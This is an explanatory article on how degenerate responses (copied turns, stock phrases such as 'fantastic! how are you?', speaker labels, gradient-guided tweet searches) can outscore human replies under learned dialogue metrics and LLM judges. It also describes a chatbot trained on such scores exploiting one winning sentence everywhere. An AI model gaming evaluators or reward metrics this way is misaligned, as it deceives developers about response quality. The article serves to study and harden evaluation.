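# How degenerate responses can maximise the scores of learned dialogue metrics

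## How a learned metric scores a response

A learned dialogue metric is a trained model that takes a conversation and a candidate response and returns a number for the quality of that response. Chatbot developers use these metrics as a cheap substitute for human judges, because paying people to rate every one of a chatbot's many versions costs too much. However, the metrics are known to score some obviously bad responses, such as a copy of what the other speaker just said, as high as human responses or higher. This is largely because of how developers train the metrics, particularly what they use as examples of bad responses.

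### Why counting shared words fails

Early dialogue researchers borrowed their measures from machine translation. The best known is BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the candidate also occur in a human-written model answer, called the reference, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. This works tolerably for translation because a sentence has a limited number of reasonable translations, but a message in a conversation can have far more reasonable replies. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a speaker proposes seeing a movie. The reference accepts and mentions a film about Turing, while the chatbot suggests doing something active instead. Both replies are sensible, but they have no words in common, so a word-overlap measure gives the chatbot a low score.

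Liu and colleagues showed in 2016 that BLEU and similar metrics agree poorly with human ratings of dialogue, which led researchers to look for better metrics. Lowe and colleagues found even less agreement than earlier studies had. Over 4,104 rated responses to Twitter conversations, human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.039 with BLEU-2, the version that counts sequences of up to two words. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

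Metrics that count shared words were also easy to game. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) showed this in *USR* with F-1, a score that combines how much of the candidate appears in the reference with how much of the reference appears in the candidate. They answered every conversation with the same string of the dataset's ten most common tokens (a full stop, a comma and eight words such as "the" and "of"). The string scored 25.6, 3.6 points more than the neural network that the dataset's creators had trained for the task.

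Collecting several references per conversation helps somewhat, but nobody can collect enough of them to cover everything a person might reasonably say. So researchers dropped the reference. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, write the resulting kind of metric as a function

s = R(c, r)

where c is the context (the turns of the conversation so far), r is the response and s is the score. A metric of this form is reference-free, or unreferenced. The scale of s differs from one metric to the next, so a comparison of two scores means something only within a single metric. R also returns a number for every possible string of words, including strings that no one would ever say. Nothing in the definition limits r to honest attempts at an answer.

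### What developers use as a bad response

ADEM, which Lowe and colleagues built in 2017, takes the most direct approach, which is to collect human ratings and fit a model to them. It compares the candidate response with a reference response as well as with the context. Crowdworkers rated how appropriate each response was, and the researchers trained the model to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the human score. The responses came from two systems that select existing sentences, a neural network that generates its own, and people who wrote new ones. ADEM therefore learned what counts as a bad response from whichever of these responses the raters marked down. Raters tend to favour short responses, so the researchers balanced lengths across scores during training to keep the model from using length as a clue.

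Ratings are expensive, and ADEM needs new ones for each new kind of conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi avoided this by taking the training labels from the conversations themselves. Their metric, USR, has several parts built on RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. They trained the retrieval part to distinguish the turn that really followed a context from a turn drawn at random from the corpus, which was the only kind of bad response used in training. The score is the model's probability that the response is the true next turn.

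It helps to write down what a perfect classifier would return here. With equal numbers of true and random turns, it is

P(true | c, r) = p(r | c) / (p(r | c) + p(r))

where p(r | c) is how often r follows this context and p(r) is how often r occurs in the corpus at large. A sentence like "I don't know" is about as common after one context as after another, so the two quantities are equal and the score is 0.5. A response twenty times likelier here than elsewhere gets 20/21, or about 0.95. Mehri and Eskenazi reach the same 0.5 by an argument in words, and they expected generic responses to score below specific ones for this reason.

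But the formula becomes zero over zero for a response that never occurs in the corpus as either a true or a random response, and the real network's output then depends on which training examples the response resembles. A copy of the context is close to this case, because people seldom repeat the previous turn word for word and a random turn from another conversation will hardly ever match it. The network can learn from such training that true responses share topic words with the context and random ones mostly do not. A copy shares all of them. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the same explanation for why metrics may judge repeated utterances to be highly relevant.

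The masked-language part of USR is trained without examples of bad responses. RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden words, first on a large body of English and then on the dialogue corpus. To score a response, USR joins it to the context, hides the words of the response one at a time, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. Three words with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 sum to about −1.0, and three with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to about −5.1, so the first phrase counts as more natural. This is a reasonable test of fluency, but it also favours whatever is easy to predict. If the response copies the context, the model can still see each hidden word there. USR then merges its parts into one overall score with a regression, whose weights come from human ratings of separate qualities such as naturalness and interest.

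Deriu and colleagues also used a simpler likelihood score, BlenderLM, which uses the language model inside the chatbot Blenderbot as a metric. This kind of score needs no examples of bad responses, because it measures only how predictable a text is.

In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) used contrastive training for MAUDE, pushing the score of the true response towards 1 and the scores of chosen false responses towards 0. They used six kinds of false response. They made three by shuffling, dropping or repeating words in the true response. The other three were well-formed sentences that belonged elsewhere: an utterance from a different dialogue, a machine-written response to a different context, and a paraphrase of somebody else's response, made by translating it into another language and back.

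MAUDE detected some of the kinds of bad response it had trained on much more easily than others. On held-out conversations from PersonaChat, a corpus of small talk between people playing assigned characters, it scored the true response 0.87 higher than a version with repeated words, 0.73 higher than a shuffled version and 0.59 higher than a machine-written response to a different context. The gap was only 0.30 for a version with words missing and 0.29, less than a third of the scale, for a random human utterance from another dialogue. The gap for random utterances was even smaller under the three simpler metrics that Sinha and colleagues tested alongside MAUDE.

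Other developers looked for a signal of quality outside the conversation. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, built DialogRPT, a family of models, from 133 million pairs of responses that they assembled from Reddit data of 2011 and 2012. In the main part of the data, each pair holds two replies to the same comment, posted within an hour of each other, where one got more direct replies, a longer thread beneath it or more net upvotes. The model gives each reply a number h, and training raises

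e^h(c, r⁺) / (e^h(c, r⁺) + e^h(c, r⁻))

where r⁺ is the more popular reply and r⁻ the less popular one. A bad response here is a real human comment that fewer people reacted to. Two further DialogRPT models check whether a response looks human and belongs to its context. For these the bad examples are random comments and the output of DialoGPT, a chatbot that its developers had trained on Reddit.

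Only the difference between the two values of h matters in that expression. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing, so training doesn't determine what absolute score a response should get, or how a response unlike any in the pairs will score. In the Reddit data, Gao and colleagues found that "lol", "wow" and "nice" go with little feedback, while question marks and words like "why" and "how" go with longer threads. A question is a good way to keep people talking on Reddit, even if it has nothing to do with what came before.

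The same laboratory, Microsoft Research, built ATT a year later with the same pairwise expression. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead trained the metric to tell human responses from machine-written ones. The machine responses came from DialoGPT and from a copy of it that the researchers repeatedly trained to fool the metric. They multiplied this classifier's score by that of another, which separates true responses from random ones, and took the square root. A response with 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.3, so it has to do reasonably well on both to get a high combined score.

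ATT therefore counts machine-written responses as bad. Mehri and Eskenazi had already criticised an earlier metric of this type for treating every human response as perfect and every generated one as imperfect. Their objection has grown stronger as chatbots have improved, because such metrics count even good machine responses as bad.

UniEval (2022) uses a language model to answer yes/no questions about a response, one for each of several qualities such as coherence and groundedness (whether the response makes proper use of a given fact). According to Vasselli and colleagues, its developers trained it on synthetic data made from 30,000 samples of Topical-Chat, a corpus in which crowdworkers discuss supplied facts, so its bad examples are artificial.

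The most recent kind of metric skips this step. An LLM judge is a large language model that gets the conversation, the response and a written instruction to rate the response, say from 1 to 5. It isn't specifically trained to score dialogue, so what counts as a bad response depends on how the model interprets the criteria in the prompt. Vasselli and colleagues tried two ways of getting the score. The direct method takes the number the model writes. The weighted method averages the numbers from 1 to 5, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the direct score would normally be 4 and the weighted score is 4.2. The weighted method produces far fewer ties.

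### Checking a metric against human ratings

Whatever the training, developers validate the result in much the same way. They collect responses, ask people to rate them, run the metric on the same responses and compute how well the two agree. The usual figure is Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's human rank and its metric rank.

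Vasselli and colleagues use a conversation from DailyDialog, a corpus of everyday English dialogues, as an illustration. One speaker is parched, and the other asks, "What did you want to drink?" The human response is about getting a soda. The other responses below, and all the ratings and scores, are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Response | Human rating (0–2) | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank, first five | Metric rank, all six |
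|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I was thinking about getting a soda. | 2.00 | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Just some water, please. | 1.67 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Anything cold. | 1.33 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| I don't know. | 1.00 | 0.70 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| My brother plays the drums. | 0.33 | 0.20 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| What did you want to drink? | 0.00 | 0.99 | 6 | – | 1 |

For the first five responses, the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, a strong correlation. The last row is a copy of the previous turn. Including it raises the sum to 34 and lowers ρ to 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03, although the metric hasn't changed. A developer whose sample contains no copies will report 0.8 and have no reason to suspect a problem.

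The copy is an example of a degenerate response: one that a human would see at once to be bad, and that a simple rule produces without regard to what the conversation calls for. (Giving one fixed sentence everywhere is another such rule, as is filling a template with words from the context.) Real validation samples contain few responses of this kind, because developers fill them with the output of systems that are trying to answer. Deriu and colleagues took 100 contexts from each of three corpora and collected responses from people and from a handful of chatbots, some good and some deliberately under-trained. Three crowdworkers rated each response from 0 to 2. These are the Spearman correlations they found, rounded to two decimal places:

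| Metric | DailyDialog | Empathetic Dialogues | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR, combined | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| USR, retrieval part | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| USR, masked-language part | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| BlenderLM | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| MAUDE | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| ATT | 0.15 | 0.39 | −0.10 |

This spread matters for interpreting what researchers later did to these metrics. ATT on PersonaChat and MAUDE on Empathetic Dialogues barely track human ratings even on ordinary responses, so it would not be very surprising if someone could fool them. Fooling USR would be more surprising, because it works rather well by the accepted test.

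Some published correlations are even higher but rest on narrow samples. Mehri and Eskenazi report a system-level correlation of 1.0 for USR, meaning that the metric ranked the systems in exactly the same order as human raters did. The five systems on Topical-Chat were a person writing new responses and a single neural network with four different settings for choosing words. For single responses, the correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.72 between one human rater and another. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend USR for tuning models, alongside human evaluation, and warn against using it to claim that one method beats another.

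Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, doubted that correlation with human ratings is enough to judge a metric. They worried mainly about the ratings, because studies are often too small, instructions are vague, and people differ in what they like. They listed the gaming of metrics separately, as an under-researched problem. They also acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that using correlation to compare two metrics leads to the wrong choice.

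Vasselli and colleagues come close to supplying such a case, and their comparison also shows how much practice has changed. Most of the metrics above are now of historical interest. DialogRPT's overall correlation with human ratings was only 0.016 on DailyDialog, so they left it out of their further tests. UniEval did better, at 0.349 on DailyDialog and 0.487 on Topical-Chat, which is respectable for a model of about 800 million parameters. These values are Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, and can't be compared directly with Spearman's. LLM judges gave the best results, and a developer who wants an automatic score in 2025 or 2026 is likely to start with one. The strongest judge tested was a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much more capable models have appeared since, so the exact figures apply to the judges of that year.

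On DailyDialog, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings was 0.562 with direct scores and 0.526 with weighted scores. Vasselli and colleagues then measured the attack success rate, the share of cases in which a metric fails to rank the human response above a deliberately bad one. It was 10 per cent for the direct version and 3 per cent for the weighted one. Part of the difference comes from ties, since a judge that gives both responses a 4 has failed to rank the human one higher. Even so, the weighted version does better on this measure, which the correlations did not show.

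## Tests with hand-made bad responses

A correlation can't show how a metric treats responses that are missing from the sample, so some researchers add such responses themselves. They take a conversation from a corpus, write a bad response to it or spoil the human one by a simple rule, and compare the metric's scores for the bad and human responses. They don't need to pay raters to establish that a sentence with its words in reverse order is worse than the original. But the result is only as reliable as their assumption about the proper score, which is safer for some bad responses than for others.

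Li and colleagues (2017) used cases with a known expected accuracy to check classifiers that try to tell human responses from machine-written ones. A perfect classifier should be right half the time when both responses are human, and every time when one is human and the other is random. Any deviation from these values counts as error. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) adapted this test to a metric that gives scores on a scale.

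### ADEM's scores for altered and stock responses

Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM on human ratings to score responses from 1 to 5. Sai and colleagues ran it on three-turn Twitter conversations from Microsoft Research in which three crowdworkers had rated response quality at least 4 out of 5 on average. A good metric should therefore score these human responses near the top of the scale. ADEM gave them 2.75 on average, even though each response was identical to the human reference that ADEM received with it.

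The researchers then replaced or altered the human response in more than a dozen ways. They also asked people to rate 150 of the results for four of the alterations.

| Response | Mean ADEM score | Share scoring above the human response | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human response, unchanged | 2.75 | – | at least 4 |
| Context repeated | 3.03 | – | – |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 86.93% | – |
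| "I will do" | 2.69 | – | – |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 | – | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64.41% | 4.83 |
| 25 very common words removed | 2.80 | 60.33% | 4.6 |
| Longer list of common words removed | 2.69 | 37.92% | 4.2 |
| Only nouns, pronouns and verbs kept | 2.80 | 56.71% | 2.78 |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47.02% | – |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 48.66% | – |
| Some words repeated | 2.70 | 37.57% | – |

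ADEM's scores cover only a small part of the scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation of its scores for human responses was 0.34, so a lead of 0.28 put the average copy of the context about 0.8 standard deviations above the average human response. "fantastic! how are you?" was about 1.3 standard deviations above it. Because the scores vary so little, this stock sentence could beat the human response in almost 87 per cent of conversations with a lead of less than half a point.

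Jumbling or reversing the words of the responses made almost no difference to ADEM's average score. Individual scores did change, but they went up about as often as down. The scores of the jumbled responses had a correlation of only 0.68 with those of the originals, whereas a metric that ignored word order would have given a correlation of 1. In one example, someone asks whether the other person wants to watch a movie today, and the reference reply is "will it rain tonight?" ADEM gave 2.22 to exactly that reply. It gave 2.7, the highest score of the six responses in the example, to the same words in reverse order with the question mark at the front.

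People still understood most responses without punctuation or common words and rated them only a little lower. But they gave only 2.78 to responses reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs, while ADEM's average score for those responses rose slightly.

Sai and colleagues collected no human ratings for the copies, the reversed sentences or the stock sentences. They assigned the copies an ideal score of 1, which is too strict in a few cases, since it is normal to answer "good morning" with "good morning". "Fantastic! How are you?" is also a decent reply to some tweets. But people had rated those conversations so highly that this stock reply can't be better than the human one in 87 per cent of them, so the finding holds without exact ratings.

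Part of the explanation may lie in ADEM's scoring function, which is

score(c, r, r̂) = (cᵀMr̂ + rᵀNr̂ − α) / β

Here c, r and r̂ are lists of numbers (vectors) that a neural network produces from the context, the reference and the candidate response. M and N are matrices that ADEM learns in training, and α and β are constants that bring the score into the range from 1 to 5. Within one conversation c and r are fixed, so the formula reduces to

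score = aᵀr̂ − b

with a standing for everything that depends on the context and the reference. This is linear in r̂. A response whose vector lies halfway between those of two other responses gets exactly the halfway score. Suppose that accepting the movie invitation and pleading unfinished homework both deserve a high score and get one. Then any response whose vector falls between them must also get a high score, whatever it says.

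Sai and colleagues blame this form for the narrow band of scores as well. They compared the vectors of 200,000 responses with their mean vector and found an average cosine similarity of 0.59, where 1 would mean that all the vectors point the same way. This measurement is more convincing than the argument from the formula, because a linear function can produce widely spread scores if its inputs are spread widely enough. The training method probably contributed too, because a model that is trained to minimise squared error and can't distinguish good responses from bad ones will do best by always predicting close to the average rating.

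(They also used ADEM's gradients to search a collection of tweets for high-scoring responses, which is a different kind of test.)

### Ryan Lowe's retrospective

Ryan Lowe, the first author of the ADEM paper, largely agreed with the criticism. In 2019 he helped launch ML Retrospectives, a website where researchers write about the flaws of their own past papers, and contributed an entry on ADEM. He praised a recent paper that had attacked the metric, almost certainly the one by Sai and colleagues, and accepted that ADEM is not very robust to fairly small changes in the data. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system.

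A student had already sent Lowe the results of a sanity check with 84 hand-made responses in seven groups. ADEM gave short responses an average of 3.5, whether they were relevant or irrelevant. Real human responses averaged 3.1, outright rubbish 2.9 and long irrelevant responses 2.7. Lowe's explanation was that the crowdworkers who wrote the human responses for the training data were badly paid and wrote as little as they could get away with, so ADEM learned to associate shortness with quality. He and his colleagues had tried to balance the lengths, but he now thought this had probably not fully solved the problem. He suspected that ADEM's limited vocabulary had turned most of the rubbish into placeholder symbols before scoring.

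A preference for short responses would explain some of what Sai and colleagues saw, such as the higher scores without punctuation, but not all of it. The very short response "I will do" scored below the human average, while copies of the context scored well above it.

The retrospective also disclosed a failed test that the original paper had left out. Lowe had run ADEM on rated Twitter responses from an earlier project and found no correlation with the human ratings. At the time, he attributed this to differences in how the two projects had collected their data. In The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*, he said he had hesitated to update the paper, partly because it seemed unreasonable to include informal results from a student he didn't know.

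ADEM was easy to exploit, since it was trained on about 4,000 rated responses and failed on ordinary tweets as well as strange ones. It is more interesting to test whether hand-made bad responses also get high scores from better-trained metrics.

### Tests on metrics with other kinds of training

Two years later, some of the same researchers ran a broader version of the test in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021). They wrote 34 rules for altering a text, mostly to make it worse, and used them to test 25 metrics across six tasks, including dialogue. The dialogue rules included repeating an earlier utterance, contradicting the speaker's earlier statement, adding a nonsensical sentence and answering with "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" A few rules, such as writing "two" for "2", should leave the quality unchanged, and were included to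 check that a metric doesn't lower the score for every edit.

They also measured how far a score ought to fall. Fifteen computer science graduates gave each rule a penalty from 0 to 10. With all scores converted to a range from 0 to 1, the deviation of a metric is

(human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before)

If people think a change should lower the score by 0.7 and the metric lowers it by only 0.1, the deviation is −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6. None of the dialogue metrics scored generic replies such as "ok" and "thanks" properly, although dull chatbots were already a well-known problem.

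The penalty is a somewhat odd standard for dialogue because the graduates judged how much a rule changes the meaning of a sentence. A change of meaning is an error in translation, but a response in conversation can mean something completely different and be just as good. For example, "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" loses the entire meaning of the original response but is still tolerable now and then.

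Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, avoided the problem by looking only at the direction of the change in score. They made twelve kinds of altered response and specified how a good metric should score each. It should lower the score in most cases, keep it about the same for a faithful paraphrase, and not raise it for certain vocabulary swaps. The error rate is the share of cases in which the metric did something else. They sampled 100 conversations for each combination of alteration and corpus, and treated two scores as equal unless they differed by more than a threshold based on a significance test.

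They chose metrics with very different training. DialogRPT learned from the popularity of Reddit comments. A coherence metric by Pang and colleagues uses GPT-2, a language model, to estimate how likely the response is after the context. The third metric predicts the satisfaction of customers who use a chatbot to book things like hotels and restaurants. These are some of the error rates, on DailyDialog for the first two metrics and on MultiWOZ, a corpus of booking conversations, for the third:

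| Change to the human response | DialogRPT | Pang's coherence metric | Satisfaction metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance from elsewhere used instead | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Previous turn copied in front of it | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction of the context | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Dull response used instead | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Words repeated | 0.86 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| References reworded, same meaning (score should stay the same) | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

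DialogRPT and the GPT-2 coherence metric had almost opposite weaknesses. DialogRPT did worst when the response began with a copy of what the other speaker had just said. Its error rate on these responses was 93 per cent over the three corpora. Some of these errors were near-ties, but in roughly three quarters of cases it scored the response with the copied turn higher than the human response alone. The GPT-2 metric almost never made this mistake, but it was much worse at recognising dull responses. Khalid and Lee include both stock sentences and whole utterances repeated from earlier in the conversation in this category, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.78 which of the two caused more errors.

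DialogRPT's errors were consistent with the bad examples its developers had used in training. They trained part of it to separate real replies from random ones, and it was best at detecting misplaced utterances, particularly on Reddit, the source of its training data, where its error rate fell to 0.13. They had not trained it on real replies with repeated words, and its error rate on these was 0.90 on Reddit, no better than on other data. MAUDE's developers did train it on repeated words, and these were the easiest kind of bad response for it to detect.

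Khalid and Lee also hid different words to estimate how much each contributed to DialogRPT's scores. In one conversation, a witness to a bank robbery says that he saw a man come in with a gun. In the altered response, he then says that he did not see a man come in with a gun, and the words "did not see" contributed more to the score than the other words. Training on votes and reply counts does not specifically teach a model to penalise contradictions.

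Some of the errors come from the rules used to make the bad responses. Khalid and Lee checked 250 altered conversations by hand and found that their rules had worked as intended in 84 per cent. In the other 16 per cent the "bad" response might be fine, so even a perfect metric would have shown an average error rate of around 0.16. DialogRPT's error rate of 0.13 for misplaced utterances on Reddit is therefore about as good as could be expected, but the rates of 0.8 and 0.9 are far too high to be explained by the rules.

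Most of the ratings in the satisfaction metric's training data were the same, and it learned to give nearly every conversation the same score, whether good or bad. Its error rates were therefore close to 1 where the score should have fallen and close to 0 where it should not have changed. The metric is useless, but nobody could gain anything by gaming it, because almost no response scores higher than any other. For DialogRPT, by contrast, an error rate of 0.98 means that the metric gives the bad response a higher score.

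### LLM judges and the role of ties

Early large language models often failed to detect a copied turn or a string of repeated words, even though they were trained on far more text than any of these metrics. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) reports tests of seven LLM judges from that year on thousands of responses from DailyDialog and PersonaChat, altered in similar ways. To pass a case, a judge had to score the original higher by a margin of 0.3 for random responses and 0.2 for the other changes to single responses.

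Google's PaLM 2 detected 62.3 per cent of the random responses, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 39.1 per cent and the open model Baize 4.3 per cent. None of the seven models detected more than 14 per cent of the responses with repeated words. In whole conversations where one speaker keeps repeating the other, ChatGPT passed 9 per cent of the cases and Meta's Llama 2 Chat passed 44.5 per cent, the highest share of any model.

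The margin lowers these numbers, because a judge failed even when it scored the original slightly higher. ChatGPT's 39.1 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it preferred the random response in the other 60.9 per cent. The comparison between judges is more informative. ChatGPT agreed with human ratings of single responses slightly better than PaLM 2 did, with an average correlation of 0.479 against 0.452, but it detected only 22.5 per cent of the bad responses on average, compared with 40.1 per cent for PaLM 2.

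Vasselli and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement between the two measures in 2025, on a benchmark made for the purpose. They used 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat, with 20 bad responses for each, or 3,200 in all. The bad responses belong to four categories:

- a speaker label such as "teacher:" in front of the text, a trick already known from a competition
- static responses, meaning the same sentence in every conversation
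- ungrammatical responses
- repetitions of the context

There is no margin this time, but a tie counts as a success for the attack.

UniEval, the metric that answers yes/no questions about a response, failed on 76 per cent of the context repetitions in DailyDialog and 4 per cent of those in Topical-Chat. A developer who had checked it on Topical-Chat alone would have concluded that copying was no longer a problem. UniEval's developers made its training data from Topical-Chat, which probably explains much of the gap. DialogRPT was likewise better at spotting misplaced comments on Reddit, the source of its training data. But the bad responses for DailyDialog were harder for other metrics too, so training data can't be the only reason. GPT-4o's direct scores failed on an average of 1 per cent of attacks in Topical-Chat and 10 per cent in DailyDialog. The bad responses in Topical-Chat may be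 easier to spot because the dataset supplies facts that a response is supposed to use, and a copied turn or a stock sentence will rarely use them.

Probability-weighted scores, which cut the rate on DailyDialog to 3 per cent, left it at 1 per cent on Topical-Chat. The model and the conversations were the same, so the improvement on DailyDialog came entirely from how Vasselli and colleagues read off the score. Suppose that GPT-4o gives these probabilities to the possible ratings of two responses (the numbers are invented):

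| | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 | Direct score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human response | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Bad response | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

The most likely rating is 4 in both rows, so the direct scores tie and the attack counts as successful. The weighted scores rank the human response higher. GPT-4o's rating probabilities favoured that response, but rounding to a whole number removed the difference. Weighting helps only when the probabilities contain such a difference. Khalid and Lee also tried weighting on the satisfaction metric, and its error rates barely changed.

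Whether a tie should count as a failure depends on how the metric is used. If a developer uses it to choose between two responses, a tie leaves them to choose at random, and they will be wrong half the time. If the metric serves as the reward in training, a tie steers the chatbot neither towards the copy nor away from it. Sai and colleagues counted only outright wins when they found that "fantastic! how are you?" beat the human response in 87 per cent of cases. Counting ties as failures too, as Vasselli and colleagues did, would make that figure the same or higher.

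Ties may also be why direct scoring correlated better with human ratings on DailyDialog, since people give many responses the same rating too. Weighted scoring gives almost all of these responses different scores, which can lower the correlation, depending on how it treats ties, without making the metric any less useful.

The judges in these studies are now old. More recent researchers have applied the design to other kinds of text, where the judge often has more information to work with than just a conversation. *YESciEval* (2025) tests judges of answers to scientific questions. It pairs each good answer with a subtly spoiled version and an extremely spoiled one, to distinguish judges that miss only the subtle errors from those that miss everything. *CARE* (2026) shows the judge a worthless answer next to the correct one, asks whether the worthless answer is right, and measures how often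 the judge accepts it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) covers 15 attack methods against LLM judges and 8 defences.

### Weaknesses that nobody thought to test

All these tests are limited because a researcher has to think of the bad response first, and the result can depend heavily on which one they choose. Of the stock sentences tried on ADEM, "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" and "I will do" scored below the average human response, but the third scored higher than nearly everything it was compared with. If Sai and colleagues had tried only the first two, they could reasonably have reported that ADEM resists stock sentences.

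An average failure rate can hide one very successful attack, even when the list of attacks is long. GPT-4o's average of 3 per cent covers 20 attacks per conversation. It would be the same if each attack worked 3 per cent of the time or if 19 never worked and one worked 60 per cent of the time. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know how often a metric makes mistakes. But for a chatbot that learns from the metric's scores, one sentence that works is enough, and the chatbot will use it everywhere. The success rate of the best single attack would therefore be more useful than the average to a developer training such a chatbot, although it would not cover sentences outside the list.

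Most rules also drop, repeat or swap only a few words, so the original human response is still recognisable. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for this, although even the simplest of them fooled some dialogue metrics. It proposes having a large language model write the adversarial responses, since a language model can rewrite the whole response as well as change single words. This fooled the metrics considerably more often than the older methods did.

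The language model still needs a starting response. Deriu and colleagues removed this requirement too, using reinforcement learning to find the strategy that a metric scores highest.

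## Searching a stock of sentences for high scores

Researchers can search for a metric's weaknesses instead of guessing them. The simplest way is to collect a large stock of real sentences, score every one as a response to the same conversation and keep the highest scorer. This brute-force search requires only the metric's scores. If scoring the whole stock takes too long, a white-box attack can narrow the search using the metric's gradient, which measures how the score changes when each number in the response's vector changes slightly. Sai and colleagues tried both methods on ADEM.

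### Following ADEM's gradient

Within one conversation, ADEM's formula reduces to aᵀr̂ − b, where r̂ is the vector of the candidate response. Both a = (Mᵀc + Nᵀr)/β and b = α/β are fixed, where c and r are the vectors of the context and the human reference.

Lowe and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers, but vectors of two numbers are enough to show how the search works. Suppose that c = (2, 0), r = (0, 1) and α = β = 1. Let M and N be identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged and are ADEM's starting point in training. Then a = (2, 1) and b = 1, so a response with the vector (x, y) scores 2x + y − 1.

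The gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, because an increase of 1 in x always adds 2 to the score and an increase of 1 in y always adds 1. If the human response lies at (1.0, 1.5), it scores 2.5. Adding 0.4 times the gradient leads to (1.8, 1.9), which scores 4.5. Adding 10 times the gradient would give 52.5, far above the top of the scale, so the formula has no maximum at all. A high-scoring vector therefore proves little until someone finds a sentence that produces it, or one close to it. Suppose the stock contains three tweets:

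| | Vector | Score | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human response | (1.0, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| Target found with the gradient | (1.8, 1.9) | 4.5 | 0 |
| Tweet A | (1.5, 1.8) | 3.8 | 0.32 |
| Tweet B | (2.2, 0.9) | 4.3 | 1.08 |
| Tweet C | (0.5, 2.0) | 2.0 | 1.30 |

Tweet A is nearest to the target, but tweet B scores higher. All vectors on a line at right angles to the gradient have the same score, so a tweet can lie far to one side of the target and still score well. A search limited to the target's near neighbours can miss such a tweet.

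### The attack on 470,000 tweets

Sai and colleagues followed the gradient to vectors that scored between 4.6 and 4.9. They had already converted a stock of 470,000 tweets from customer-service conversations into vectors. For each high-scoring vector, they fetched about 400 of the nearest tweets, ran ADEM on them and kept the one with the highest score. They then scored the whole stock for comparison.

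| Response | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human response | 2.75 | 0.34 | 1.44 | 4.19 |
| Best of 400 near neighbours | 3.62 | 0.29 | 3.24 | 4.3 |
| Best of the whole stock | 3.93 | 0.24 | 3.39 | 4.7 |

The neighbour search achieved about three quarters of the possible gain while scoring fewer than one tweet in a thousand. This shortcut is hardly necessary for ADEM, because scoring the whole stock with stored vectors of 50 numbers takes only about 24 million multiplications. It is more useful for metrics that run a large network on every pair of context and response.

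An average of 3.93 is less remarkable than it looks, because any imperfect metric overrates some sentences, and picking the highest of 470,000 scores tends to select those. If the tweets' scores followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread as ADEM's scores for human responses, the highest would be about 4.35 on average. The scores alone therefore don't reveal an unusual weakness in ADEM, and the quality of the highest-scoring tweets matters more.

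Annotators gave 250 of the top-scored responses an average of 1.9 out of 5. Sai and colleagues also asked them to rank the five responses ADEM scored highest for each conversation, but most were so bad that the annotators had no preference. In one conversation, a speaker is getting over a cold. The human reply, expressing hope that the cold clears up soon, scored 2.9 from ADEM and 5 from people. A tweet offering "an autographed one" with a link scored 3.9 from ADEM and 1 from people.

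Customer-service tweets may not include a good reply to every conversation, and the annotators didn't rate randomly chosen tweets for comparison, so ADEM's choices could even be slightly better than random ones. But a stock of this size almost certainly contains a better answer to someone with a cold than an offer of an autograph. Lowe and colleagues had also found a few bad responses with high ADEM scores without searching for them. In a conversation about high school flings and college relationships, one chatbot responded "king james". A person rated this 1, while ADEM's score, adjusted to match the mean and spread of the human ratings, was 5.

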